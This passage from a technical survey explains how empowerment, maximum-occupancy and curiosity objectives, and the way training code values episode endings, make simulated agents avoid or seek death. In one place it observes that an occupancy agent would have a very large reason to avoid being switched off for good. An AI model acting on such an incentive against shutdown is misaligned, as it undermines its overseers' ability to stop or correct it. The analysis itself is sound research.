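A horizon can also be too short for an agent to notice danger. In *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton describe a game companion that looked two steps ahead and ignored the player's wounds until death was a few steps away. A longer horizon would have required more computation and might have made the companion too cautious, so they instead made a character's actions less reliable as its health fell. An action has its normal effect with a probability equal to the fraction of health remaining, and otherwise the character does nothing. With this change, each wound lowers empowerment at once, and the companion began to protect the player from injury as well as death. The evidence is qualitative and comes from a few staged scenes, but the method addresses a weakness of the scarce-food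 world, where an agent in need can act as well as a satisfied one until it dies.

### Energy budgets

Belikov's research agenda, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), applies a similar idea to energy. Belikov is mainly concerned that an empowerment-seeking agent may spend all its time with one easily controlled object that has many settings, such as an elaborate switch. If every action uses energy, and low energy makes the agent's movements noisy or disables some of them, staying with the switch eventually lowers the agent's empowerment. Belikov argues that the agent can therefore acquire a drive to avoid low energy and to return periodically to places where it can recharge. It would forage, play for a while and go back to its base, without any reward for eating.

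Belikov proposes a predator–prey simulation in which an agent's intended action $a$ becomes

$$a_{\text{effective}}=m(e)\,a+\sigma(e)\,\epsilon$$

where $e$ is the energy level, $m(e)$ shrinks the movement as energy falls, $\sigma(e)$ increases the noise, and $\epsilon$ is random. In one suggested version, for energy between 0 and 1, $m(e)=e$ and $\sigma(e)=-\ln e$, apart from limits at the extremes. If the average squared size of an intended action is at most 1 and the agent senses the effective action exactly, the formula for a noisy channel gives about 3.1 bits per action at 90 per cent energy, 0.3 bits at half energy and almost nothing at 10 per cent. The agent would thus lose most of its empowerment long before it ran out of energy, and even a short horizon could register the loss.

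However, detecting its loss of control is not enough to make the agent return to its base. If the nearest food lies beyond the horizon, a greedy agent cannot tell which way to go. Belikov's argument relies on an agent that optimises long-term reward, and such an agent could learn the route.

Belikov argues for the drive to forage and return but has not yet reported any results from the simulation, and plans to release the code as it is developed. The proposed measurements include average energy, time spent on toys and the energy level at which an agent starts moving steadily towards prey. Belikov would also run the simulation without the effect of energy on movement, and compare moving prey with stationary food, since an agent might chase prey simply because they are interesting to control.

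*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) did test an empowerment-seeking agent with an energy budget, though a simpler one. The agent lives on a 5×5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It can store 30 units of energy, uses 1 per step and gains 15 from a meal. It dies at zero energy, but until then its movements are fully reliable. A source may be empty, and the agent can find out only by standing on it.

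With a horizon of five steps, the agent went to one food source, stayed near it and explored only a little. It found food without a reward for eating, but it didn't alternate between foraging and roaming as Belikov describes. The other source was eight moves away, beyond its horizon. Extending the horizon to ten steps would have raised the number of action sequences to check in each state from 3,125 to almost 10 million, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote judged to be too much computation.

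The agent may have been drawn to food for a reason other than avoiding death. With more than about six units of energy, it could not starve within the steps it considered. It also senses its energy level, so near food it can end up in the same cell with different amounts of energy, depending on whether it has eaten. These extra outcomes raise empowerment much as a pushable box does, and they would probably attract the agent even if running out of energy were harmless. Repeating the experiment with the energy level hidden from the empowerment calculation, but with starvation still fatal, would help separate the two explanations.

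## Agents that maximise the variety of their future paths

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote put a second agent into their 5×5 world with two unreliable food sources. The empowerment-seeking agent had stayed near one source, but this one travelled between the two 13.3 times per thousand steps. It follows the maximum occupancy principle, a theory of behaviour without external rewards that Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues proposed in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024). Such an agent tries to keep its future as varied as possible, and it eats and avoids danger only because it can't go on moving if it dies.

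Death scores zero under this principle, as it does under empowerment, but for a different reason. The difference matters when the agent's state can still vary after death.

### The objective

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. It is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 3 bits for eight equally likely ones. A maximum occupancy agent chooses its policy $\pi$, the probabilities with which it acts in each state, to maximise

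$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\alpha\,H(A\mid s_t)+\beta\,H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\Big)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\right]$$

The first entropy is that of the agent's next action. The second is that of the next state given the action, so it comes entirely from randomness in the world. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each entropy counts, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. In most of their experiments, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, so those agents were rewarded for varying their actions but not directly for randomness in the world.

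Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues justify the choice of entropy with three requirements on $C(p)$, the gain from taking a path of probability $p$. Rarer paths must give larger gains, $C$ must change smoothly, and the expected gain from a two-step path must be the sum of the expected gains from its steps. Because probabilities multiply along a path while gains add, only $C(p)=-k\ln p$ meets these requirements, and its average is entropy. Unlike empowerment, this entropy adds up across steps, so an occupancy agent can use standard reinforcement learning methods to look ahead with no fixed horizon.

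The agent must also act variably to earn its score. Empowerment uses a distribution over actions only to rate a state, whereas this agent chooses its actions from the distribution. For $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ in a deterministic world, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V(s')}$, where $s'$ is the state it leads to and $V$ is in natural units. A fatal action therefore always has some chance of being taken. For an agent with nine actions and otherwise safe surroundings, a safe action is about $10^{94}$ times as likely as a fatal one if $\gamma=0.99$. If $\gamma=0.5$, it is only nine times as likely, so an agent that discounts the future this heavily would soon kill itself by accident.

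### Why a dead agent scores zero

In these models, a dead agent can only stay where it is, and that action has only one result, so both entropies are zero at every later step. A living agent that can always choose freely among nine actions earns 3.17 bits per step, or about 317 bits in total with $\gamma=0.99$, and would lose all of it by dying.

Holding this agent still for five steps reduces the same sum by about 5 per cent, whereas a greedy agent with five-step empowerment gives a five-step hold the same score as death. An occupancy agent would therefore have a small reason to avoid being paused and a very large one to avoid being switched off for good.

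Zero is the worst possible score only because entropy can't be negative. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote found the opposite in active inference, a framework in which an agent minimises a cumulative cost by acting to reach preferred states and reduce its uncertainty. When they set the cost of being dead to zero, many of their agents rated near-starvation above a full store, because dying ended the costs. A cost of about 1,382 was consistent with the agents' specified dislike of starving. They used 100 in their main comparison because the higher figure made the agents long-lived but very repetitive.

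A similar problem arises in a variant that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention but do not pursue, where a negative $\beta$ penalises unpredictable results and so makes the objective resemble empowerment. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=-1$, an agent with nine actions scores below zero wherever its next position is equally likely to be any of ten or more cells. If it couldn't leave such a place, it would do better to die, which scores zero. True empowerment is never negative, so an agent maximising it could at worst be indifferent between living and dying.

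The survival drive also depends on which actions the program counts as available in each state. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested an agent that maximised *relative* entropy, which meant acting as randomly as its current options allowed. A dead agent has only one option, and taking it counts as perfectly random, so death scored as well as any living state, and the agent soon died. In the lava world of Salge and colleagues, death would also score as well as life for an occupancy agent with $\beta=0$ if a dead agent's ineffective commands still counted as available actions.

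### Food, a predator and a pole

The first survival experiment used four connected rooms of 5×5 cells, each with food in one corner. The agent could step to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, or stay put. Each step used one unit of energy from a store of up to 100, and the agent died at zero. In runs of 50,000 steps with 10 units per meal, the occupancy agent roamed through all four rooms, while an agent that moved at random starved before seeing much of them. When its energy was low and food was close, the occupancy agent's policy narrowed to a single action. It ate less often when it had a larger store, as expected if it eats only to keep moving.

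Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the occupancy agent with one that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, plus a tiny bonus for food. To match the two agents' lifetimes, they made the reward-seeking agent act at random 45 per cent of the time. It spent most of its time near one food source. Because the lifetimes were matched on purpose, the comparison can show how the agents lived but not which objective is better at preventing death. The reward-seeking agent probably had some margin of safety, since it lived as long as the occupancy agent despite acting at random nearly half the time.

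In the second experiment, the agent shared its world with a predator that tended to move towards it. The agent had a 2×3 refuge that the predator could not enter, but the only food was outside, in a corner of a 4×7 area with an obstacle in the middle. One meal filled the agent's energy store, which usually held 15 units. The occupancy agent often drew the predator around the obstacle and then reached the unguarded food. It went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, while an agent rewarded for survival, with a matched lifetime, made up to 90 per cent of its circuits clockwise. The occupancy agent ran from the predator when it had plenty of energy, but risked capture to reach the food when it was close to starving.

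The third experiment again used the pole on a cart. The agent died if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of the track. The agent rewarded for survival kept the pole almost upright, as far from death as possible, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side.

When randomness in the world counts towards the score, agents can be drawn to places where their actions have unpredictable results. In one version of the cart experiment, the agent's pushes sometimes failed in the right half of the track. Among agents with a positive $\beta$, those with a higher $\beta$ spent more time there, and under some settings this shortened their lives considerably. Foresight can reduce this attraction. In a version of the four-room world where one room moved the agent at random, agents with $\beta=0.3$ spent less time in that room as $\gamma$ rose, because they couldn't reliably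 reach food from inside it.

### Side by side with empowerment

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also ran greedy empowerment maximisers in two of these worlds. In the four rooms, an agent with five-step empowerment started with 30 units of energy in the centre of a room. It went back and forth between the food and the centre, where it could reach the most cells. On the cart, an agent with three-step empowerment, each step lasting ten time units, held the pole close to upright. Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023) likewise found, in *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, that empowerment-seeking agents kept to a small set of states and actions.

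Part of this contrast comes from the agents' different horizons. The occupancy agents in the four rooms and in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid used $\gamma=0.99$, which gives weight to roughly the next 100 steps, while the empowerment agents looked only five steps ahead. In the two-source grid, only the occupancy agent looked far enough ahead to take the second source into account. An empowerment agent with a comparable horizon might have travelled more, but it would still have had no reason to vary its route for its own sake.

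More varied behaviour shortened the agents' lives. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote adjusted how strictly their active inference agent followed its best option. At the strictest setting, it spent 99.8 per cent of its time on one food source and lived for 4,883 steps on average, compared with 539 at the loosest. The active inference agent whose lifespan was closest to the occupancy agent's had a setting near the loose end of the range. The occupancy agent ranged more widely, spending 42 per cent of its time two or more steps from food, compared with 22 per cent for that active inference agent. The occupancy agent avoids starvation, especially once its energy falls to 15 or below, but it does not aim to maximise its lifespan.

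### The objection that death is a high-entropy state

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, argues that this account of survival relies on a convenient simplification of death. In the simulations, a dead agent stays still forever, and nothing about it is uncertain. When a real body dies, its molecules spread into their surroundings and approach thermal equilibrium, the highest-entropy state available. An agent that values entropy without qualification should therefore find death attractive.

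Kiefer thinks it escapes this conclusion only if someone has already drawn a line between agent and environment. Splitting the model into actions and states draws this line implicitly, because it assumes an agent with a set of actions it can lose. Kiefer concludes that the survival drive comes from this implicit constraint as well as from long-term entropy maximisation, and compares the constraint to the explicit demand for control in empowerment.

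The formula shows when the objection applies. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, an agent with nine actions whose results are certain receives a reward of at most 3.17 bits per step. If its remains move at every step after death to one of 1,000 equally likely arrangements, and the model records which, the reward after death is almost 10 bits per step, and the agent should seek death.

Even without decay, death scores zero under a positive $\beta$ only if nothing else in the world keeps changing at random. In another of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' experiments, an agent could open a fence for a pet that wandered at random. The fence was open about half the time with $\beta=0$ and almost always with $\beta=1$, because the pet's wandering added to the agent's score. Nothing in that world could die, but if the agent had died with the fence open, the pet's wandering would have kept adding to the score under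 the same formula.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote cite Kiefer's view that the constraint keeping an agent alive is explicit in active inference and implicit in the occupancy principle, but they do not address the argument about decaying bodies. In their account, occupancy agents avoid death because it can be modelled as an absorbing state with a single action, which removes all future variety. Kiefer questions this assumption, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's program builds it in by fixing the value of every zero-energy state at zero.

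The best reply to Kiefer is that most of the survival results use $\beta=0$, a setting in which the agent counts only its own choices. A dead agent makes no choices, so it scores zero however disordered its decaying body becomes, and this doesn't require assuming that the world stops changing. Kiefer notes that the experiments used this setting but directs the objection at the general principle. That is fair, because the principle's proponents present the entropy of states as part of it.

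A second reply applies when $\beta$ is positive. The formula rewards uncertainty about the next state given the present one, rather than disorder in the state itself. If the model describes the agent's remains only as "dispersed", they stay dispersed, and the entropy of the next step is zero. It is also zero if the model tracks every molecule under deterministic laws. Death becomes attractive only when the model distinguishes between arrangements of the remains and is random enough that the next arrangement is unpredictable.

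Together these replies defeat the claim that entropy maximisers must be drawn to death, but they don't remove the need for a boundary. The first relies on knowing which events count as the agent's actions, and why the movements of its molecules don't. The second depends on how the modeller defines a state.

### Why a disordered death still has zero empowerment

Suppose that death leads to one of eight outcomes, all equally likely whatever the agent does. The entropy of the outcome is 3 bits. It is still 3 bits once the action is known, so the mutual information between action and outcome is $3-3=0$. This is true however the agent chooses its actions, so its empowerment is also zero. The same holds for any number of outcomes, because the proof that an absorbing state has zero empowerment requires only that every action lead to the same distribution of sensor readings.

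The table compares a living agent with four ways of modelling death, in bits over a single step:

| Situation | Entropy of actions | Entropy of the next state, given the action | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive, nine actions with nine different results | 3.17 | 0 | 3.17 |
| Dead, one action, nothing changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead, nine commands that do nothing | 3.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Dead, one action, eight equally likely outcomes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
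| Dead, nine commands, eight equally likely outcomes | 3.17 | 3 | 0 |

The entropy columns give the highest values the agent could reach. An occupancy agent avoids death only if the modeller removes the dead agent's options and, when $\beta$ is positive, also makes what happens after death fairly predictable. An empowerment-seeking agent avoids death without either precaution, provided that death ends its influence. That assumption is closer to what death does to an animal or a power cut does to a robot.

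So the part of Kiefer's objection about the boundary applies to empowerment, but the part about disorder doesn't. To calculate empowerment, the modeller has to specify which physical events are the agent's actions and which are its sensor readings. Once a body has dissolved, it has no actuators or sensors left, so strictly speaking its empowerment is undefined. It comes out as zero only because the modeller keeps the old variables and lets the actions have no effect.

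How much empowerment an agent loses can depend on where its boundary is drawn. Suppose one controller runs two robots, and the first robot is destroyed. If the agent is the first robot, with its own motors and sensors, its empowerment falls to zero. If the agent is the controller together with both robots, it loses only some of its empowerment, as it might if it lost a limb.

This is an admission that empowerment can't explain why there is an agent to preserve, or where that agent's boundary lies. Once the boundary is set, empowerment predicts what the system will protect. That leaves a real gap in a theory of life, and the boundary is central for enactive theorists, who hold that a living thing produces its own. The gap is smaller for a machine, because its designers decide which outputs and inputs enter the calculation, and therefore what counts, for that machine, as being switched off.

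## Learning agents whose episodes can end

The designers of a learning agent also decide what value to give the end of an episode. In the simulations described so far, death mostly scores zero because the dead agent's actions no longer make any difference. A reinforcement learning program usually stops the run and sets the value of everything afterwards to zero, without calculating whether the agent's actions still make a difference. Whether the agent learns to stay alive then depends on whether the reward it expects from continuing is above or below zero.

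### The value of the end

A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise its return, the discounted sum of its future rewards. Many algorithms keep an estimate $V(s)$ of the return from each state and correct it after every step. When the agent receives a reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the target for the state it has just left is

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends at } s'\\ r+\gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

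The second line uses the agent's estimate of the next state's value in place of rewards it has not yet received, which is called bootstrapping. Leaving out this estimate when an episode ends gives the end a value of zero. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes this convention as equivalent to entering an absorbing state that yields no reward. The designer writes this value into the program, so the agent never learns it from experience.

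An agent that expects positive rewards loses by ending the episode, and one that expects negative rewards gains. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that universal agents, idealised learners that consider a whole class of possible environments, likewise avoid death if their rewards are positive and seek it if their rewards are negative.

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best in a task that never ends, but it does if episodes can end, because only a living agent collects the constant. With $\gamma=0.99$, an extra 0.1 per step adds 10 to the value of living forever and doesn't change the value of dying. Robot designers use this effect on purpose. For example, *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching robots to move, includes a constant positive reward at every time step to discourage early termination and keep the total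 reward positive.

Exact empowerment is never negative, so under this convention it can't give an agent a reason to end an episode. An agent that receives 2 bits at every step would lose about 200 bits by dying. But almost any other positive reward would have a similar effect. An agent given a random reward between 0 and 2 at every step, regardless of what it did, would also learn to avoid death. So survival in an ordinary episodic task is weak evidence for anything special about empowerment.

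### Skill discovery and a missing constant

Learned rewards related to empowerment often come from skill discovery, where an agent practises many behaviours without a task. The best-known example is the method that Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, call DIAYN. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill $z$, which is just a label, and the agent acts on that label until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the current state and guesses the label. The agent's reward is

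$$r=\ln q(z\mid s)-\ln p(z)$$

where $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill in the first place. The average of this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states. Eysenbach and colleagues interpret maximising that information as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills.

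Subtracting the second term, $\ln p(z)$, can change whether the agent should end the episode, even though nothing the agent does can change the term itself. Suppose there are 10 equally likely skills, so $p(z)=0.1$, and the discriminator always gives the right one a probability of 0.5. Without the subtraction, the reward at each step is $\ln 0.5$, or about −0.69. With $\gamma=0.99$, continuing forever is worth about −69 and ending the episode is worth zero, so the agent should end it. With the subtraction, the reward at each step is $\ln 0.5-\ln 0.1$, or about 1.61, so continuing is worth about 161 and the agent should stay alive.

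The table repeats the calculation for other discriminators:

| Probability given to the correct skill | Value of continuing, without subtracting $\ln p(z)$ | Value of continuing, with the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 230 |
| 0.5 | −69 | 161 |
| 0.1 (chance) | −230 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −300 | −69 |

Without the subtraction, even a perfect discriminator only makes the agent indifferent between living and dying.

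In an appendix, Eysenbach and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the term. The first concerns an agent that ends up in an absorbing state, for example with all its sensors broken. The discriminator can then do no better than chance, so without the term the agent would receive $\ln 0.1$ at every step, or −230 in total. In practice, researchers restart the episode at that point and the program records zero for the rest of it, which is far too high. Subtracting $\ln p(z)$ at every step raises all the rewards so that the broken state is worth zero, matching what the program records.

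Their second reason is that the term keeps the reward at or above zero as long as the discriminator does better than chance, which encourages the agent to stay alive. Without the term, they write, the agent would do best to end the episode immediately. They add that designers can drop the term in tasks where this incentive can help, such as mountain car, where a car has to get up a hill as quickly as possible.

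When all skills are equally likely, the subtracted term amounts to a survival bonus. With 10 skills it adds $\ln 10$, or 2.30, to the reward at every step. *HuMBLE* also adds a constant, but here its size follows from information theory. Only this constant gives a score of zero to a state that reveals nothing about the skill, which matches the zero empowerment of an absorbing state.

The reward is never negative when averaged over skills, but it can be negative for a particular skill in a particular state. Suppose a skill has to cross an area that the other nine skills normally occupy, and the discriminator gives it a probability of only 0.01 there. It receives −2.30 at each step. If the discriminator recognises it perfectly on the far side, it receives +2.30 at each step from then on. With $\gamma=0.99$, the agent gets a higher return by crossing than by ending the episode only if the crossing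 takes at most 68 steps. In experiments by Eysenbach and colleagues, a simulated one-legged hopper learned to balance and to hop, but also to dive, although a fall normally ends the episode in that task. Negative rewards might help to explain the diving, but a dive could also earn a high reward simply because it is easy to recognise.

The formula is still common, and *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) presents it as a standard starting point. But many newer methods leave out a related term because it discourages exploration. Ji and colleagues, whose empowerment-seeking agent learned to make tools in Crafter, train a network to score how well a skill matches a change in the agent's state. To turn this score into an estimate of $\ln q-\ln p$, they have to subtract this term, which is the logarithm of the average exponentiated score over all skills.

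Ji and colleagues compromised by leaving the term out for the first 30 per cent of training, phasing it in over the next 50 per cent and keeping it for the rest. With this schedule, the agent learned seven or eight of Crafter's 22 achievements. It learned far fewer when they included the term throughout, and more than nine when they omitted it throughout, but without the term its values no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. While the term is missing, a score of zero doesn't mean "no information", so the built-in value of death has no fixed relation to the scores of living states. The drive to survive could therefore be stronger or weaker than empowerment would justify, or could even reverse.

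### Estimates that fall below zero

Direct estimates of empowerment can also be negative. Mohamed and Rezende trained a network, the decoder, to work out which sequence of actions led from one state to another. Their estimate is based on

$$H(A)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a\mid s',s)\big]\le I(A;S')$$

where $H(A)$ is the entropy of the action sequences and $q(a\mid s',s)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the sequence the agent actually took. A perfect decoder makes the two sides equal.

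With ten equally likely sequences, $H(A)$ is 3.32 bits. If the decoder assigns them equal probability, the correct one gets 0.1 and the empowerment estimate is zero. If the correct one gets only 0.05, the estimate is −1 bit, even though true empowerment there might be 3 bits. An agent that learns from the summed estimates with $\gamma=0.99$ and expects −1 bit everywhere values continuing at −100, so it prefers to end the episode. The risk is greatest early in training and in unfamiliar places, where the decoder has been trained on few examples.

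When Ji and colleagues rebuilt this method to compare it with their own, they found the training unstable and replaced every negative estimate with zero. That removes any incentive to die, but if all the states ahead have negative estimates, they now score the same as death. This can leave the agent indifferent between living and dying even if it would have plenty of control in those states. Its indifference would come from a badly trained network, unlike that of the agents in the scarce-food simulation, which expected to starve. Ji and colleagues' own estimate is also a lower bound, so in principle it can fall below zero.

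### Dying as a way to start again

The opposite problem arises if the program treats the restart as an ordinary step. The target then includes $\gamma V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and death becomes a way to reach $s_0$.

Suppose an agent is stuck in a place where it has 1 bit of empowerment, while the starting state offers 3 bits that it could keep indefinitely. A greedy agent compares 3 bits with 1 and dies. An agent that sums empowerment with $\gamma=0.99$ makes the same choice by a wide margin, unless the program ends the episode at death or the restart takes a long time:

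| What follows death | Value of staying, in bits | Value of dying, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The episode ends | 100 | 1 |
| Immediate restart | 100 | 298 |
| Restart after 50 steps with zero empowerment | 100 | 181 |
| Restart after 150 steps with zero empowerment | 100 | 67 |

Each value includes the 1 bit that the agent collects before it moves on. The agent would accept up to 109 steps of complete helplessness to reach the better starting state. An agent that already had more than 3 bits would avoid the restart, so the same program can produce both caution and recklessness in different parts of one map.

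Two programs could use the same empowerment estimate and the same simulated world and still train agents that respond to death in opposite ways. The outcome depends on whether the code that computes the learning target stops at the end of an episode or continues into the next one. If it stops, the agent learns as if death were permanent, even if a restart always follows.

### Curious agents without a termination signal

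In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) removed the termination signal to see how agents would play if curiosity were their only reward. Their agents received a reward for every transition they predicted badly, and nothing for points scored in the game. The signal for the end of an episode could have given them information about the game's real objective. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for each step alive is enough to obtain a high score. If the agents had kept the signal, the researchers could not have told whether they had learned to play from curiosity or from avoiding termination.

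The researchers therefore included rewards from the next game in the value estimate. This made death an ordinary transition, which an agent would avoid only if what came afterwards was boring. The agents did avoid dying, because a new game begins with a scene they have already seen many times and predict well, so it offers little reward. In Breakout, the remaining bricks form increasingly complicated patterns as the game goes on, and losing the last life replaces them with the familiar full wall.

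Burda and colleagues tested curious agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents outscored a random player in 75 per cent of the Atari games with one method of representing the screen, and in 70 per cent with another. In some games, such as Ice Hockey, they could do worse than a random player. Scores measure survival only in games where staying alive brings points. Episode length is a more direct measure, and Burda and colleagues plotted it for a version of Pong in which curious agents controlled both paddles. The rallies grew longer during training, until they lasted so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

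The experiment shows that an agent can learn to avoid death without being built to value survival. A curious agent avoids dying because death returns it to the start of the game, which has become boring. This explanation doesn't apply to an empowerment-seeking agent, because familiarity doesn't reduce empowerment. Such an agent has a reason to avoid the restart only if the start offers less control than its present state. If a Breakout paddle has as much influence over the game with a full wall of bricks as with a broken one, the agent has no such reason.

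With learned estimates, familiarity may have the opposite effect. The agent has the most data about states near the start, so its decoder is likely to be most accurate there, and the estimate is a lower bound that rises as the decoder improves. States late in an episode may score lower only because the agent has seldom reached them. Mohamed and Rezende did not test for this effect, but it resembles the behaviour of Mantiuk and colleagues' simplest agent, which gave untried places a score of zero and stayed where it started. Without the termination signal, an agent like this might learn to die to return to the familiar states near the start.

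The two rewards also differ when the restart is random. A curious agent can never learn to predict where it will appear next, so it keeps getting rewarded for dying. Burda and colleagues demonstrated the general problem by putting a television in a maze. The agent could change the channel, and each change brought up a random picture, which drastically slowed its progress towards the goal. An empowerment-seeking agent gains nothing from the randomness itself, because its actions don't influence where it reappears. But it may still gain from dying if it is likely to reappear somewhere that offers more control than it has now.

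### Running out of time

Many episodes end only because they reach a time limit. Researchers set these limits to save computation and to expose an agent to many different situations. If the program treats a timeout as a death, the agent learns that a healthy state is worth nothing beyond its last reward.

Pardo and colleagues distinguish tasks that have a real deadline from tasks where the time limit is only a convenience for training. They argue that in the first case the agent needs to know how much time is left. Otherwise the same state is sometimes followed by more rewards and sometimes by nothing, and the agent learns an inaccurate average. In the second case, they argue, the program should keep bootstrapping at the timeout, as if the episode had continued, and use a value of zero only when the environment itself ends the episode.

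In their hopper test, when the agent knew the time left and the program treated the limit as a real end, it learned to throw itself forward in the last moments, gaining some extra distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but by then it had no further reward to lose. When the program instead kept bootstrapping at the timeout, the agent learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours, although its training episodes had lasted only 200 steps.

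Pardo and colleagues reduce the problem to two states. An agent can wait in the first state for no reward or jump to the second, which gives a reward of 1 immediately and -1 at every later step. It can't leave the second state. An agent that knows how much time is left jumps at the last possible moment. Without that information, it does best never to jump if the episode lasts more than one step.

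An agent that sums empowerment up to a known deadline would behave similarly. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a ledge that offers 3 bits but kills it with probability 0.05 and a safe path that offers 2.8. With one step left, it chooses the ledge, which has an expected value of 2.85 bits. With two or more steps left, it chooses the path, because the risk of losing the later steps outweighs the small gain. An agent that collects 2 bits per step has about 200 bits to lose if it expects to go on forever, but only 19 if it has ten steps left. Treating timeouts as deaths can therefore make an agent more willing to risk real death.

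The effect also occurs in ordinary tasks. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports that common simulated robot tasks stop after 1,000 steps by default, and that some, including the hopper, also end early under certain conditions. It found that bootstrapping at the time limit improved results considerably, especially for robots that often reached it. It also found that researchers often overlook how termination is handled or don't document it. This makes it hard to compare agents' survival across papers, because part of any difference may come from how timeouts are handled.

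### Hazards and safer paths

The best-known survival results from learned empowerment largely avoid these problems, because Mohamed and Rezende used the greedy rule, which doesn't sum rewards over an episode. Adding the same constant to every estimate would not have changed their order, so their sign didn't matter. The resets also ensured that the agent always had a next state to score. Without resets, the network might have given a dead state any score.

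The lava would eventually have filled the maze, where the agent chose among nine actions at every moment. The predator scenario used a physics simulation in which the agent and predator were balls rolling on a surface with friction. The agent chose the direction and strength of a push, and learned to keep away from the predator because its estimated empowerment was highest at a distance.

Mohamed and Rezende checked their estimates against exact calculations only in static rooms with at most 400 states. The estimates matched closely there, with a correlation of 1.00 in a two-room world and peaks in the same places. The worlds with hazards had too many states for an exact calculation, so the example runs show that the learned estimates could produce protective behaviour, but not how accurate the estimates were when the agent was in danger.

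Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, presented empowerment as a measure of safety. In their view, an agent with many reachable futures can act to prevent the bad ones. They placed a ball in a square box, 20 units wide, with a thick wall across the middle. Two tunnels led through the wall. The nearer one was narrow, and the one further from the goal was wider. The agent learned from images and received

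$$R(s)=\mathbf{1}_{\text{goal}}+\beta\,\mathfrak{E}(s)$$

which is 1 for reaching the goal plus a bonus for empowerment over five steps. As Zhao and colleagues increased $\beta$, the agent showed a stronger preference for the longer route through the wide tunnel.

The result fits their account, but nothing in this world could kill the agent. If it hit a wall, the program moved it back to the nearest free spot. The narrow tunnel scored low because its walls limited where the agent could go. As with the pit and the wall in the corridor, the score might well have been high if the narrow passage had been a bridge over a drop. So the experiment shows that the agent prefers open space, which is safer only when the danger comes from being confined.

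The end of the episode affects this experiment too. An episode stopped when the agent reached the goal or after 200 steps, so reaching the goal also cut off the empowerment bonus. Let $b$ be the average bonus per step. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Zhao and colleagues used, waiting forever is worth $20b$, while the goal is worth 1. If $b$ were above 0.05, the agent would get more reward by never reaching the goal. Below that level it should still go to the goal, but the bonus makes up for part of the reward lost by taking a detour. With $b=0.04$, the agent loses only a fifth as much from a delay as it would without the bonus. Some of the apparent preference for the safer tunnel may therefore be due to the extra bonus the agent received on a longer journey.

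Ji and colleagues provide a much larger and more recent test in Crafter, a game where the agent can die. They trained the agent five times, with different random seeds, and evaluated each version in 128 new worlds. It unlocked seven or eight achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without external rewards. In each evaluation, the agent sought states with high empowerment for the first 100 steps, then carried out a single skill for up to 900 more. In one episode, it collected wood and made a table and a sword during the first 100 steps. From that point, different skills led it to plant a tree, build a furnace, sleep or defeat an enemy.

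These numbers measure survival only indirectly. An agent has to be alive to build a furnace, but it can collect several achievements quickly and then die. The average number of steps before death would be more informative, especially for the first part, where the agent is seeking empowerment. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in Crafter, rewards more than about 20 steps away also have little influence, so slow dangers such as hunger might affect the agent's choices only when they become urgent.

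Ji and colleagues compared an empowerment-seeking agent with one that received a reward of 1 for every step alive. The comparison could be a better test if that reward equalled the first agent's average estimated empowerment, because both agents would then lose roughly the same amount by dying. Any remaining difference in lifespan would be easier to attribute to how empowerment varies between living states. Rerunning both agents with the restart treated as an ordinary transition would show whether either still avoided death when the program no longer assigned death a value of zero.

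## Proposals to make artificial agents mortal on purpose

Whether a learning agent treats death as a loss can depend on one line of its training code. Some researchers want self-preservation to have a deeper basis, so they propose machines whose continued existence really depends on what they do. They think only such machines could find anything meaningful or care about anyone else.

### Having something to lose

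Froese and Ziemke (2009) set out an approach called enactive AI in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. They ask what it would take to build a system to which things matter from its own point of view. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, but the cold matters only to the people in the room.

Some researchers think that a body with sensors and motors isn't enough to make a robot want anything, and that adding motives by hand doesn't help. They discuss a robot with two inputs that its designer calls hunger and thirst. The inputs steer the robot, but the researchers think it wants to drink only metaphorically, because the labels mean something only to an observer.

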